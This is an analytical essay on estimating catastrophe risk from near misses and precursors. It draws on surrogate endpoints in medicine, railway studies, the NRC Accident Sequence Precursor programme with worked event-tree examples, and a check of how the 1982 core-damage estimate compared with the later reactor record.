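Repairs also change which faults are left. Suppose a plant starts with ten noisy faults, each of which causes a near miss about once a year with a q of 1 in 1,000. It also has two quiet faults, each of which causes an event about once a century, and half of those events are catastrophes. Each group contributes 0.01 catastrophes a year. The operator permanently repairs every fault the first time it appears. After five years, almost all the noisy faults have gone, and near misses have fallen by 99%, from ten a year to less than one a decade. The catastrophe rate has fallen by only about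 half, because the quiet faults have probably not appeared yet and so have not been repaired.

The whole five-year record contains about ten near misses, or two a year. An analyst who multiplied that rate by 1 in 1,000 would estimate 0.002 catastrophes a year, which is about 30 times the risk still coming from noisy faults but only a fifth of the plant's total risk.

Wortman and colleagues conclude that nobody can put a probability on undiscovered failure modes, some of which may first appear as the catastrophe itself. This seems a little too strong, because a plant's recent near misses give some evidence of how many failure modes remain undiscovered. Many probably remain if most of those near misses were of a kind that engineers had never seen, and fewer if nearly all were repeats. But this evidence covers only failure modes that tend to cause near misses before they cause a catastrophe,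 and some may not.

Repairs can also hide a real link between precursors and accidents, because people are most likely to act on the clearest warnings. The link is easier to see when nobody acts. Tamuz describes how analysts at the US aviation reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent wake of Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right officials, who took no corrective action until wake turbulence had caused several accidents.

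Precursors can also disappear from the record when nothing has been fixed. Tamuz points out that organisations often use the same reports to discipline people, which gives them a reason to stop filing reports. The events most likely to go unreported are presumably those that make someone look bad, and these are not necessarily the least dangerous.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has the most developed theory of when one measure can stand in for another. Deaths in a drug trial may be rare or take years to occur, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or more frequent outcome such as blood pressure or tumour size. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

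To make this usable, Prentice turned it into a condition on death rates:

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the death rate at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once a doctor knows how the surrogate has behaved, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome.

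Prentice's worked example comes very close to precursor analysis. Researchers wanted to know whether they could judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The death rate is the sum of two parts:

(share of women without such a diagnosis × their death rate) + (share with one × their death rate).

The first part is the bypass term, and the death rate in the second corresponds to q. For the condition to hold, screening may change how many women have an advanced cancer, but not the death rate in either group. The definition of "advanced" must therefore be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women diagnosed with an advanced cancer face the same risk of death. These requirements conflict for any precursor, because a wider definition shrinks B but groups together events with different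 values of q.

Whether the condition holds also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Similarly, a count of runway near misses might be a fair way to judge new runway lighting but a poor way to judge a new autopilot.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that meet his criteria. He cited a large trial in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not have the expected effect on deaths from heart disease. More than thirty years later, the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* still describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

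A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. This is called the surrogate paradox. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, on the theory that this would prevent sudden deaths. Two of the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991). Non-lethal events such as fainting were equally common in both groups, so counting those would not have revealed the harm either.

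*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. In terms of precursors, the first is that more precursors never go with a lower risk of catastrophe. The second is that the safety measure does not make high precursor counts more likely, whatever threshold defines "high". The third is that, among systems with the same precursor count, those with the safety measure are no more dangerous than those without it. The heart drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they evidently failed the third condition.

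Researchers can check these conditions only where they have recorded the true outcome. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out that meeting the conditions in one study ensures they hold in the next only if the relation between marker and outcome stays exactly the same, which they consider unlikely. For a catastrophe that has never happened, such as one involving a new kind of reactor or an AI system, researchers have no earlier study in which to check the conditions.

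Their alternative is to work out how far the relation would have to shift before a treatment that improves the marker did harm. A rough version of this calculation is easy for precursors. In the example where half of the risk came by bypass routes, halving the precursors cut the total risk by a quarter. That gain would vanish if q doubled or if the bypass rate rose by half. Neither seems likely if the operator halved the precursors by improving the lighting, but a 50% rise in the bypass rate is plausible if the operator did it by installing automation that the crew do not fully understand.

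*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the cautious approach further by using a marker in the way that works best in the worst case consistent with the data. When the data cannot rule out that the marker improves in patients who are getting worse, the method gives it almost no weight. Similarly, in conservative Bayesian inference, an analyst who assumed the worst learned almost nothing from near misses.

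### Tests that data could pass or fail

One test is to compare the causes of near misses with the causes of accidents. If each cause accounts for the same share of near misses as of accidents, every cause has the same q, and removing any of them cuts near misses and accidents by the same proportion. In the first worked example, the mild events made up 90% of precursors but led to only 8% of catastrophes. This test would detect that mismatch if there were enough catastrophes to compare.

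Two railway studies have compared the causes of near misses and accidents. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), a University of Strathclyde thesis, sorted 240 incidents at one company into near misses, damage, and injury or death, and assigned them a total of 750 causes from a list of 21. Only knowledge-based errors, training and procedures differed significantly in frequency between the groups. The thesis calls this "qualified support" for the idea that near misses and accidents share causes. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses in which Dutch trains passed red signals.

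This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The British data spread 750 causes over 21 categories and three groups, an average of about 12 per cell, so the comparison could easily have missed large differences. The most serious group also combined deaths with injuries, so the result may not carry over to disasters.

Another test is correlation across units such as plants, airlines or clinical trials, but the result depends on what the analyst correlates. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Some patients take drugs to shrink the tumour before surgery. If the tissue removed in surgery contains no invasive cancer, the patient has had a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had this response suffered relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of those who did not. Yet treatments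 that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more relapses. Across the trials, a treatment's effect on responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapses and similar events.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen. A treatment can affect survival directly, without acting through the patient's first response. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment. And doctors often give stronger treatment to patients whose first response was poor, which narrows the gap in survival, much as repairs after a near miss narrow the gap in accident risk. It is therefore more useful to check whether the plants that cut their near misses most also had the largest fall in accidents. Finding that plants with more near misses have more accidents is not enough to show that reducing near misses reduces accidents.

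Even a strong correlation can weaken over time. Across 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a drug's effect on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues link the drop to better treatments for patients whose disease had already progressed. Progression is the precursor in this example, and q was no longer stable because what happened after progression had changed.

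The most direct test is to fit the relationship between precursors and accidents on some plants or years, forecast accidents in the rest, and check whether the forecast is more accurate than one based on exposure alone. The analyst has to fix the list of precursors beforehand, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always find something that came before it. This makes it hard to refute Corcoran, who argues that severe accidents without precursors are rare and that those which seem to have none had precursors nobody recognised. But an accident whose precursors were not on the list belongs in the bypass term, because the count gave no warning of it.

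Such a test needs a lot of accidents. At the plant where a campaign removed 80 mild precursors, an analyst who trusted the raw count would expect about 0.02 catastrophes in the next ten years, while the correct figure is 0.1. Most likely there will be none, which is consistent with both figures. With 100 such plants, the raw count would imply about two catastrophes, and the correct figure is about ten. The test would then be decisive, but only after ten catastrophes had happened, because ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times if the forecast of two were right.

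## How does nuclear regulation turn a plant event into a probability of core damage?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot wait for enough meltdowns to estimate q from accident records, so it uses a model. When something goes wrong at an American reactor, NRC analysts enter the event into a risk model of that plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. They have done this since 1979 in the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, and probably no other industry has developed the method so fully.

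The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated the risk of reactor accidents by tracing hypothetical chains of failures and multiplying their probabilities. The programme grew out of a review of that study by the independent Lewis Committee, which in 1978 advised the NRC to make more use of operating data and to apply the same kind of calculation to any potentially significant precursor. The inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 also called for a systematic evaluation of operating experience, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The NRC had started the programme by the end of that summer.

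The first models were crude. Analysts had one set of event trees for each of the two main American reactor types, and each set covered only four initiating events (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). They reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and in 1982 published an estimate of the core damage rate that the industry disputed. Since the analysis of 1994 events, analysts have used much more detailed models that capture the features of individual plants.

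### From an event report to a probability

The analysis starts with reports that plants must file by law whenever they depart from the terms of their licence or a safety function fails. The NRC stations inspectors at every plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Analysts therefore have less reason to worry that the count reflects people's willingness to report, as it did with the voluntary aviation reports. However, plants do not usually have to report the failure of one of several redundant sets of equipment, and four of the five precursors that the NRC first listed for 2023 had no event report and were found by inspectors.

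Staff at Idaho National Laboratory screen the reports for events that meet listed criteria, such as a shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. They can also keep any other event they think could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85% of reports. An NRC analyst examines the rest, and can often show with a simple worst-case calculation that an event falls below the threshold.

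The remaining events go into the plant's model. Its event trees branch at each safeguard, and a fault tree for each branch traces the safeguard's failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. For example, an emergency generator may fail because its engine does not start, debris blocks its cooling water, or someone left it switched off after maintenance.

The analyst then changes the model to match what happened. If the plant lost outside power, the analyst sets the probability of that event to 1 and of every other initiating event to zero. The analyst also sets any equipment that failed or was out for maintenance to "failed". Everything else keeps its normal failure probability, even if it worked during the event. The software then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.

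The analyst treats the failures as certain but keeps the normal failure probabilities for whatever worked, since those successes were partly luck. If the analyst also set those to "worked", every event that ended safely would score zero. The results therefore depend on how accurate the normal failure probabilities are and on whether the model includes the important paths to core damage.

### Two kinds of score

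An initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, is scored by its conditional core damage probability, or CCDP. A degraded condition is equipment that was broken or weakened when nothing was challenging it. For this the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability, or ΔCDP, over the time that the condition lasted:

ΔCDP ≈ (core damage rate with the fault − normal core damage rate) × duration.

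The analyst subtracts the normal rate because the plant would have had some risk anyway. Slides from the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* give a maximum duration of one year, even if the fault lasted longer. If a reactor shuts down while some of its equipment is already degraded, the analyst calculates both scores and keeps the higher one.

An event counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, as an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and as a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The highest score on the NRC's list of significant precursors is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island, scores 1 in 1,000, the minimum for the list.

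The minimum conditional core damage probability (CCDP) at which an initiating event counts as a precursor varies by plant. The NRC sets it at 1 in a million or the CCDP the plant would have if it permanently lost its normal feedwater and the condenser that removes its heat, whichever is higher. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the count, but it also means the cutoff for risk differs between plants. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana led to a shutdown with a CCDP of 6 in a million. It was not a precursor because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million, but a milder event in Texas four months later was.

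### A small event tree

Suppose a plant loses outside power and has the two backup generators from the earlier reactor example. Each fails one time in 50, and both fail together about one time in 500. If at least one generator runs, electric pumps cool the core, and the chance that they and their backups all fail is 1 in 100,000. If neither runs, the plant still has a steam-driven pump, which fails one time in 20. If that pump works, the operators have until the batteries run out to restore power, and they fail one time in ten. If the pump fails, they have only half an hour, and they fail seven times in ten. All these values are illustrative.

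| Path to core damage | Both generators available at the start | One generator in maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| No generator runs, the steam pump works, power returns too late | 0.002 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.00019 | 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0019 |
| No generator runs, the steam pump fails, power returns too late | 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.00007 | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.0007 |
| A generator runs, but the electric pumps and their backups fail | 0.998 × 0.00001 = 0.00001 | 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.00001 |
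| CCDP | 0.00027 | 0.0026 |

The power cut is an important precursor if both generators are available. If one is in maintenance, the probability of core damage is about ten times higher and the power cut becomes a significant precursor, even if the other generator starts at once and power is barely interrupted.

The reason a generator is unavailable also matters. If it tried to start and failed, the same cause may stop the other one too. If we assume that one failure in ten disables both, the second generator now fails at least 10% of the time instead of 2%, and the CCDP rises to about 0.013.

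Now suppose that the plant never lost outside power, but engineers discover that one generator could not have run at any time in the past three months, for a reason that did not affect the other. American plants lose outside power about 0.03 times per reactor-year, according to data used in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021). The chance of a power cut in those three months was therefore about 0.0075, and the broken generator raised the chance of core damage in a power cut by about 0.0023. Multiplying the two gives a ΔCDP of roughly 2 in 100,000, which makes the failure a precursor but not an important one.

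Real generator failures can give results close to this. After a generator failed a test at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in September 2023, Hunter (2025), in *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator ‘1B’ During Testing*, calculated a ΔCDP of 1 in 100,000 for one of the site's two reactors and half that for the other. The NRC counted this failure as two precursors.

Overlapping outages need more care because the model already includes some chance that equipment is out for maintenance. In the NRC's models, a generator is in maintenance about 1.5% of the time, or about 32 hours in three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was in maintenance for 15 hours of that time, the analyst makes no adjustment. But if one was broken for 15 days and the other was in maintenance for seven of them, the analyst separately scores the eight days with one generator out and the seven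 days with both out, then adds the results.

### Two power cuts

On 24 July 2024 a fire in an electrical switchyard cut off outside power to Unit 1 of the South Texas Project. The reactor shut down automatically, and the diesel generators and emergency feedwater pumps started. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the event a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 4 in a million, which means the model would predict about one damaged core if the same event happened 250,000 times.

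Another power cut had scored 200 times as high. On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts of perhaps 130 miles an hour damaged all six outside power sources at Duane Arnold, a single-reactor plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and both of its diesel generators supplied power. About ten hours later, debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water supply for one of the generators, and the operators opened a bypass. Outside power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours.

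*Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) analyzes this event. The analysis set the probability of losing outside power to 1 and treated the clogged strainer as failed. It also treated a diesel fire pump that was in maintenance when the storm hit as failed, but allowed for operators putting it back into service. Because the lines were down for almost a day, the analysis ruled out restoring outside power within 12 hours. Both generators had run throughout, but the model kept their normal probabilities of failing. The resulting CCDP was 8 in 10,000. About 35% of it came from one path, in which both generators fail, both high-pressure cooling systems fail and nobody restores power within half an hour.

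The score depends heavily on modelling choices. The plant had portable pumps and generators, known as FLEX equipment, for emergencies of this kind. Without them the CCDP would have been 7.8 in 1,000, nearly ten times higher. But there was little experience of how reliable FLEX equipment is. The probabilities that operators would fail to use it properly were placeholders that the model's developers thought reasonable. Making those human errors five times as likely raised the score to 1.9 in 1,000. Doubling the chance that the generator with the bypassed strainer would stop running raised it to 1.5 in 1,000.

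Hunter gives a range of 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 to cover uncertainty in the model's input values. The version without FLEX equipment falls well outside that range because it changes what the model includes. The best estimate was just below 1 in 1,000, but six of the nine alternative versions were above it. A preliminary analysis, which assumed that nobody could restore outside power within 24 hours, gave exactly 1 in 1,000. That result would have made the storm the first significant precursor since the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, and the NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

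The method is still useful for ranking events, and it is much better at that than at estimating the probability of core damage for any one of them. Even the lowest of the nine versions of the score, 5.8 in 10,000, is about 145 times the score of the South Texas event, so there is little doubt about which event was worse.

### What the record looks like

American plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and the other 24 yielded nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth that had no event report. Three of the ten were at South Texas, where the programme had previously recorded only one. Another two came from a single generator failure at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, which counted once for each reactor. Precursors are therefore not as independent of one another as a Poisson calculation assumes.

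Only two of the ten scores came from the programme's own analyses. The other eight came from the NRC's inspection process, which grades a plant's mistakes by colour. A "white" finding, the most common grade that year, means a ΔCDP between 1 and 10 in a million.

From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. The ten years to 2018 had 138, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019). Significant precursors have also become rarer, with 41 listed for 1969 to 1979, 12 for the 1980s, three for the 1990s and one since then, even though far fewer reactors were running in the early years. The NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 qualified as an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors.

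However, two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the summed risk. On average, each of the two carries about 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72. If plants had avoided half of those 72, the count would have fallen by 49% but the summed risk by only about 18%. One more event with the average risk of the two would have raised the count by about 1% and the summed risk by about a third.

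A trend in the count is therefore mostly a trend in events that contribute little to the risk. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2024) shows a falling count for 2014 to 2023 (p = 0.01). A steady rate would produce a trend that strong only about one time in 100. The summed risk showed no trend (p = 0.9), and a year later the count showed none either (p = 0.6). The ten-year total fell from 80 to 74 between the two analyses, which suggests that a year with about 16 precursors had dropped out of the window and a year with ten had entered it.

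The summed risk is a better measure of safety than the count of events, but it is much noisier. If events occur independently, the standard error of a sum of scores is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The count gives every event a score of 1, so its standard error is √74, or about 12% of the total. The standard error of the summed risk is at least 46% of the total because two events dominate, and it is higher if those two are unequal.

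Hunter concludes from the lack of any significant increase that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true. If the underlying rate of important precursors doubled from two per decade to four, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in the next ten years.

The total number of precursors can also hide a change in their causes. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, tying the record for any three-year period, during a decade with the lowest total ever.

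Changes in the method also complicate comparisons over longer periods. Before 1987 the programme had no numerical threshold, and 23 of the 63 precursors it listed for 1985 scored below 1 in a million. But the NRC thinks that its early screening missed many failures of single pieces of equipment that would count today, and that its simpler early calculations may have overstated the risk of some events. Sattison considered it inappropriate to read overall risk trends from the reports. The drop in significant precursors is probably too large for changes in method to explain, but a change of 20% or 30% in the total count could easily result from them.

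### The ASP index

The NRC publishes the summed risk as the ASP index, named after the programme's initials. In outline, the index for a year is

(CCDPs of that year's initiating events + the share of each degraded condition's risk that falls in that year) ÷ reactor-years.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain why such a sum estimates the core damage rate. The expected number of core damage accidents is the probability of each thing that could go wrong times its CCDP, added up over all of them. The observed precursors are a sample in which each condition appears at about its true frequency, so adding their CCDPs and dividing by the reactor-years approximates the rate. Double counting coinciding faults still tends to make the result too high.

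The index treats old faults differently from the count. Of the 90 degraded conditions that the programme found from 2009 to 2018, 26% had existed for at least ten years. Suppose a fault adds 1 in 100,000 a year to a plant's core damage probability and goes unnoticed for ten years. The count records it as one precursor in the year it is found, with a score that covers a single year. The index adds 1 in 100,000 to each of the ten years. The index's method is more accurate, but the most recent years will tend to look safer than they were, because some of the faults that plants have now will not be found until the 2030s.

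Neither the count nor the index can include risks that the models leave out. Most of the NRC's plant models do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts must allow for those by judgement. For example, a pump fault at the Farley plant in Alabama scored about 5 in 10 million in an initial calculation in 2023, and Hunter warned that fires, which Farley's model lacked, could push it over the threshold. A later inspection finding put it below the threshold. Wheatley and colleagues cite research that found the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the non-negligible precursors in the US between 2000 and 2010. Those events had happened in operation, so analysts could see them and improve the models. Paths that are missing from the models and have not yet produced an event are part of the bypass term, and nobody knows how large that part is.

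### Simpler models and fixed weights

Detailed models of different plants are hard to compare. The model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees, 21,730 basic events and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Models from different countries also differ in what they cover and how they treat human error. An event at one plant may therefore score higher than an event at another because the plants differ or because their models do.

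Ayoub and colleagues at ETH Zurich have therefore built two generic models, one for each of the main reactor types. The model for Leibstadt's reactor type has 75 fault trees and 224 basic events. To apply it to a particular plant, the analyst marks as failed any safety system the plant lacks and leaves the rest at standard values, based mostly on American data. The researchers intend the models as a single "ruler" for events anywhere in the world, accurate to about a factor of ten. That is too coarse to settle whether the Duane Arnold storm was above or below 1 in 1,000, but precise enough to distinguish it from the power cut at South Texas.

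Unlike most detailed models, the generic ones also include a small chance that a single cause, such as poor procedures or a weak safety culture, disables several different systems at once. The ETH group used its database of past events to help set that chance. But the models cover only reactors running at power and mostly faults that begin inside the plant, so they leave out the earthquake and flood that struck Fukushima.

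Britain's railways simplify further with the Precursor Indicator Model, the weighted risk figure that Collier describes. Each type of event has a fixed weight, so nobody has to analyse every incident separately, and a railway has enough incidents for the total to be fairly stable from month to month. But all events of one type count the same. A nuclear index built this way would have given South Texas and Duane Arnold equal scores because both lost outside power, despite the 200-fold difference between them.

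## Have estimates made from precursors turned out to be right?

Two American programmes have run long enough for later events to test such estimates. US reactors have operated for more than four decades since the period covered by the first official estimate of their core damage rate, and the space shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews. Engineers kept changing both the reactors and the shuttle as they learned, so a mismatch between an early estimate and the later record can mean that the estimate was wrong or that the risk changed.

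### The 1982 estimate

The NRC programme's first estimate, which the industry disputed, came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) narrowed 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 down to 529, and then to 169 precursors. They called 52 of these significant because each had roughly a 1 in 1,000 or greater chance of ending in severe core damage. They added up the precursors' chances and divided by 432 reactor-years of operation to estimate a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. This was 34 to 90 times the rate of core melting estimated in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which was about 0.05 per 1,000 reactor-years.

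About half of the upper figure comes from the accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the core and so entered the sum with a probability of 1. That accident alone, in 432 reactor-years, gives a rate of 2.3 per 1,000. The probabilities for the other 51 significant events add up to 0.94, of which 0.39 comes from the Browns Ferry fire, 0.25 from a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, and 0.30 from the remaining 49 events combined. The estimate therefore depends mostly on one accident and on how the analysts judged two near misses.

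The lower figure includes a rough correction for counting the same path more than once. It implies 0.73 accidents in the 432 reactor-years, when there was actually one. Sattison gives a single figure of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for the period, the same rate as counting only the Three Mile Island accident.

Precursors could still add information, because one accident by itself is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from 0.06 to 13 per 1,000 reactor-years. But in the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report, William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre that did the work, suggested that the report's estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. He also expected the many changes to plants since 1979 to reduce the future rate substantially.

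### How the industry scored the same events

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, produced its own scores for most of the 52 events. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compared these with Minarick and Kukielka's. Basin and Erdmann's team worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka but was separate from theirs.

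Apart from Three Mile Island, the institute re-scored 47 events from the Oak Ridge study. Its scores were at least ten times lower than the study's for 30 events, lower by a smaller factor for 16, and higher for one. For two events, its score was more than 1,000 times lower. The institute gave only upper limits, so the gaps may be larger. Its 47 scores add up to about 0.03, compared with 0.93 in the Oak Ridge study.

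Much of the difference came from judgments about what else the operators could have done. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry disabled the main systems for pumping water into the reactor at high pressure. The operators used relief valves to lower the pressure so that other pumps could take over, but later lost control of the valves for about three and a half hours. The two groups drew similar event trees for the fire but assigned very different probabilities to the branches.

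| Branch | Oak Ridge study | Industry institute |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling fails | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Operators cannot lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling fails | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability of core damage | 0.39 | below 0.0036 |

These three branches account for most of each result. They give 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.33, with the study's values and 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035, with the institute's.

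The largest disagreement is about the first branch. One small pump, which normally drives the control rods, kept running throughout the fire and could deliver about 100 gallons a minute. According to one calculation, about 218 gallons a minute would have kept the core covered from forty minutes after shutdown. The operators could have raised the pump's output to about 225 by opening one valve, but they did not. The study left such options out of its estimate, while the institute gave them a lot of weight. Neither choice is plainly wrong, because the fire can't be repeated to measure how often a crew would think of opening the valve.

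The two groups also ranked the events differently. The event that the institute considered the most dangerous after Three Mile Island was 44th on the Oak Ridge list.

Three Mile Island provides a rough test of the two sets of scores. If a set is right, its scores for the other events should add up to roughly the number of accidents expected in the same 432 reactor-years. The study's scores add up to about one, and one accident happened. The institute's scores imply about a 3% chance of any accident. One accident is not enough to show which set is right, but this one was more than ten times as likely under the study's scores as under the institute's.

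The institute also objected to the sum itself, because it adds an accident that happened to hypothetical accidents in sequences that ended safely. There is something to this. Suppose a precursor escalates with probability q. If it ends safely, the analyst scores it q, and if it escalates, the analyst scores it 1. The average score is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × q = 2q − q²,

which is nearly twice q when q is small. A sum built this way can therefore be about twice the true rate. Basin and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to treat only the first part of the Three Mile Island sequence as the precursor and give the later failures their normal probabilities. If that made its score small, the total would fall from 4.5 to about 2.2 per 1,000. With the institute's scores for the other events it would fall to 0.07, so the choice of scores matters far more than the choice of formula.

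Basin and colleagues concluded that the method was reasonable for finding and ranking dangerous events, and that the industry-wide total could show trends if analysts calculated it the same way for each period. They did not accept the total as a prediction, because plants had already corrected many of the faults behind it. For example, clogged strainers had cut off the backup water supply at Point Beach in Wisconsin and at Kewaunee, and the operators had since removed the strainers.

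### The record since 1980

Oak Ridge National Laboratory then analysed the events of 1980 and 1981 with an improved version of the method. It found 58 precursors and estimated a core damage rate of 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, down from 2.3. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, additional protective features and weaker links between failures. However, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, Oak Ridge's report on those two years, cautions in its abstract that not all of the decreases in failure rates were statistically significant.

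Luck may also have played a part. The three largest events accounted for 85% of the earlier sum. With about 70 reactors running, about 38% of two-year periods would contain no event of that size, even if nothing had improved.

Since then the United States has had no core damage accident at a commercial reactor. An average of about 100 reactors operated over the 46 years from 1980 to 2025, or roughly 4,600 reactor-years. The table shows how many accidents each estimate implies over those reactor-years at a constant rate.

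| Estimate | Rate per 1,000 reactor-years | Accidents implied since 1980 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minarick and Kukielka, upper figure | 4.5 | 21 | 1 in a billion |
| Three Mile Island alone | 2.3 | 11 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Minarick and Kukielka, lower figure | 1.7 | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Precursors of 1980–1981 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 48% |
| Industry scores, without Three Mile Island | 0.07 | 0.3 | 73% |

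The 1982 estimate would have been far too high as a forecast. By the rule of three, the average rate since 1980 was below about 0.65 per 1,000 reactor-years, well under half the estimate's lower figure. But the publishers expected the rate to fall, and the industry changed its control rooms, training and emergency procedures after Three Mile Island. Either the plants became much safer or the estimate was too high when it was made, and the clean record is consistent with both explanations.

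The estimate from 1980 and 1981 has done better, but the test was easy. The expected number of accidents over 46 years was less than one, so there was about a 50% chance of having none. The industry's much lower scores fit the accident-free record slightly better, and a rate of zero would fit it best.

Scores from later years are even harder to test in this way. Sattison lists the precursors from 1984 to 1997 in tenfold bands of conditional core damage probability. If every event were at the bottom of its band, the scores would add up to about 0.03 accidents over those 14 years, and if every event were at the top, to about 0.27. No accident happened, and the chance of that was at least three in four at either end of the range. Even if every event were at the bottom of its band and the scores were ten times too low, the chance of no accident would still have been about 76%.

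### Reactors in the rest of the world

The worldwide record fits the estimates less well. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018) count three to five core damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The events are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the total depends on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one event or three. Risk models of individual plants typically put the chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, so even the highest estimate implies only about one event. If one was expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The gap is wider for large releases of radiation, with two to four observed and about 0.1 expected.

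These figures test the plant models rather than a count of precursors, but the NRC's scores come from the same kind of model. The American estimate from 1980 and 1981 would imply about two accidents if applied to the whole world, which is closer to the recorded number than the plant models' estimates are. This could be a coincidence, since reactors outside the United States differ in design and regulation.

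According to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), two of the three accidents followed paths that risk models of the time did not cover properly. At Three Mile Island, the operators could not tell what was wrong because the control room instruments were poor. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that no analysis had considered. Fukushima came from a recognised type of risk, though some would dispute that. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000, but the rate for all three accidents is about four times that figure. In terms of the basic formula, the study did fairly well on the paths it included but left out a bypass term larger than all of them combined.

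With so few meltdowns, Sornette and colleagues also looked at less severe events. They used a database of 99 nuclear incidents, each of which had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage. The probability that a loss is at least S follows a power law:

Pr(loss ≥ S) = C/S^0.7.

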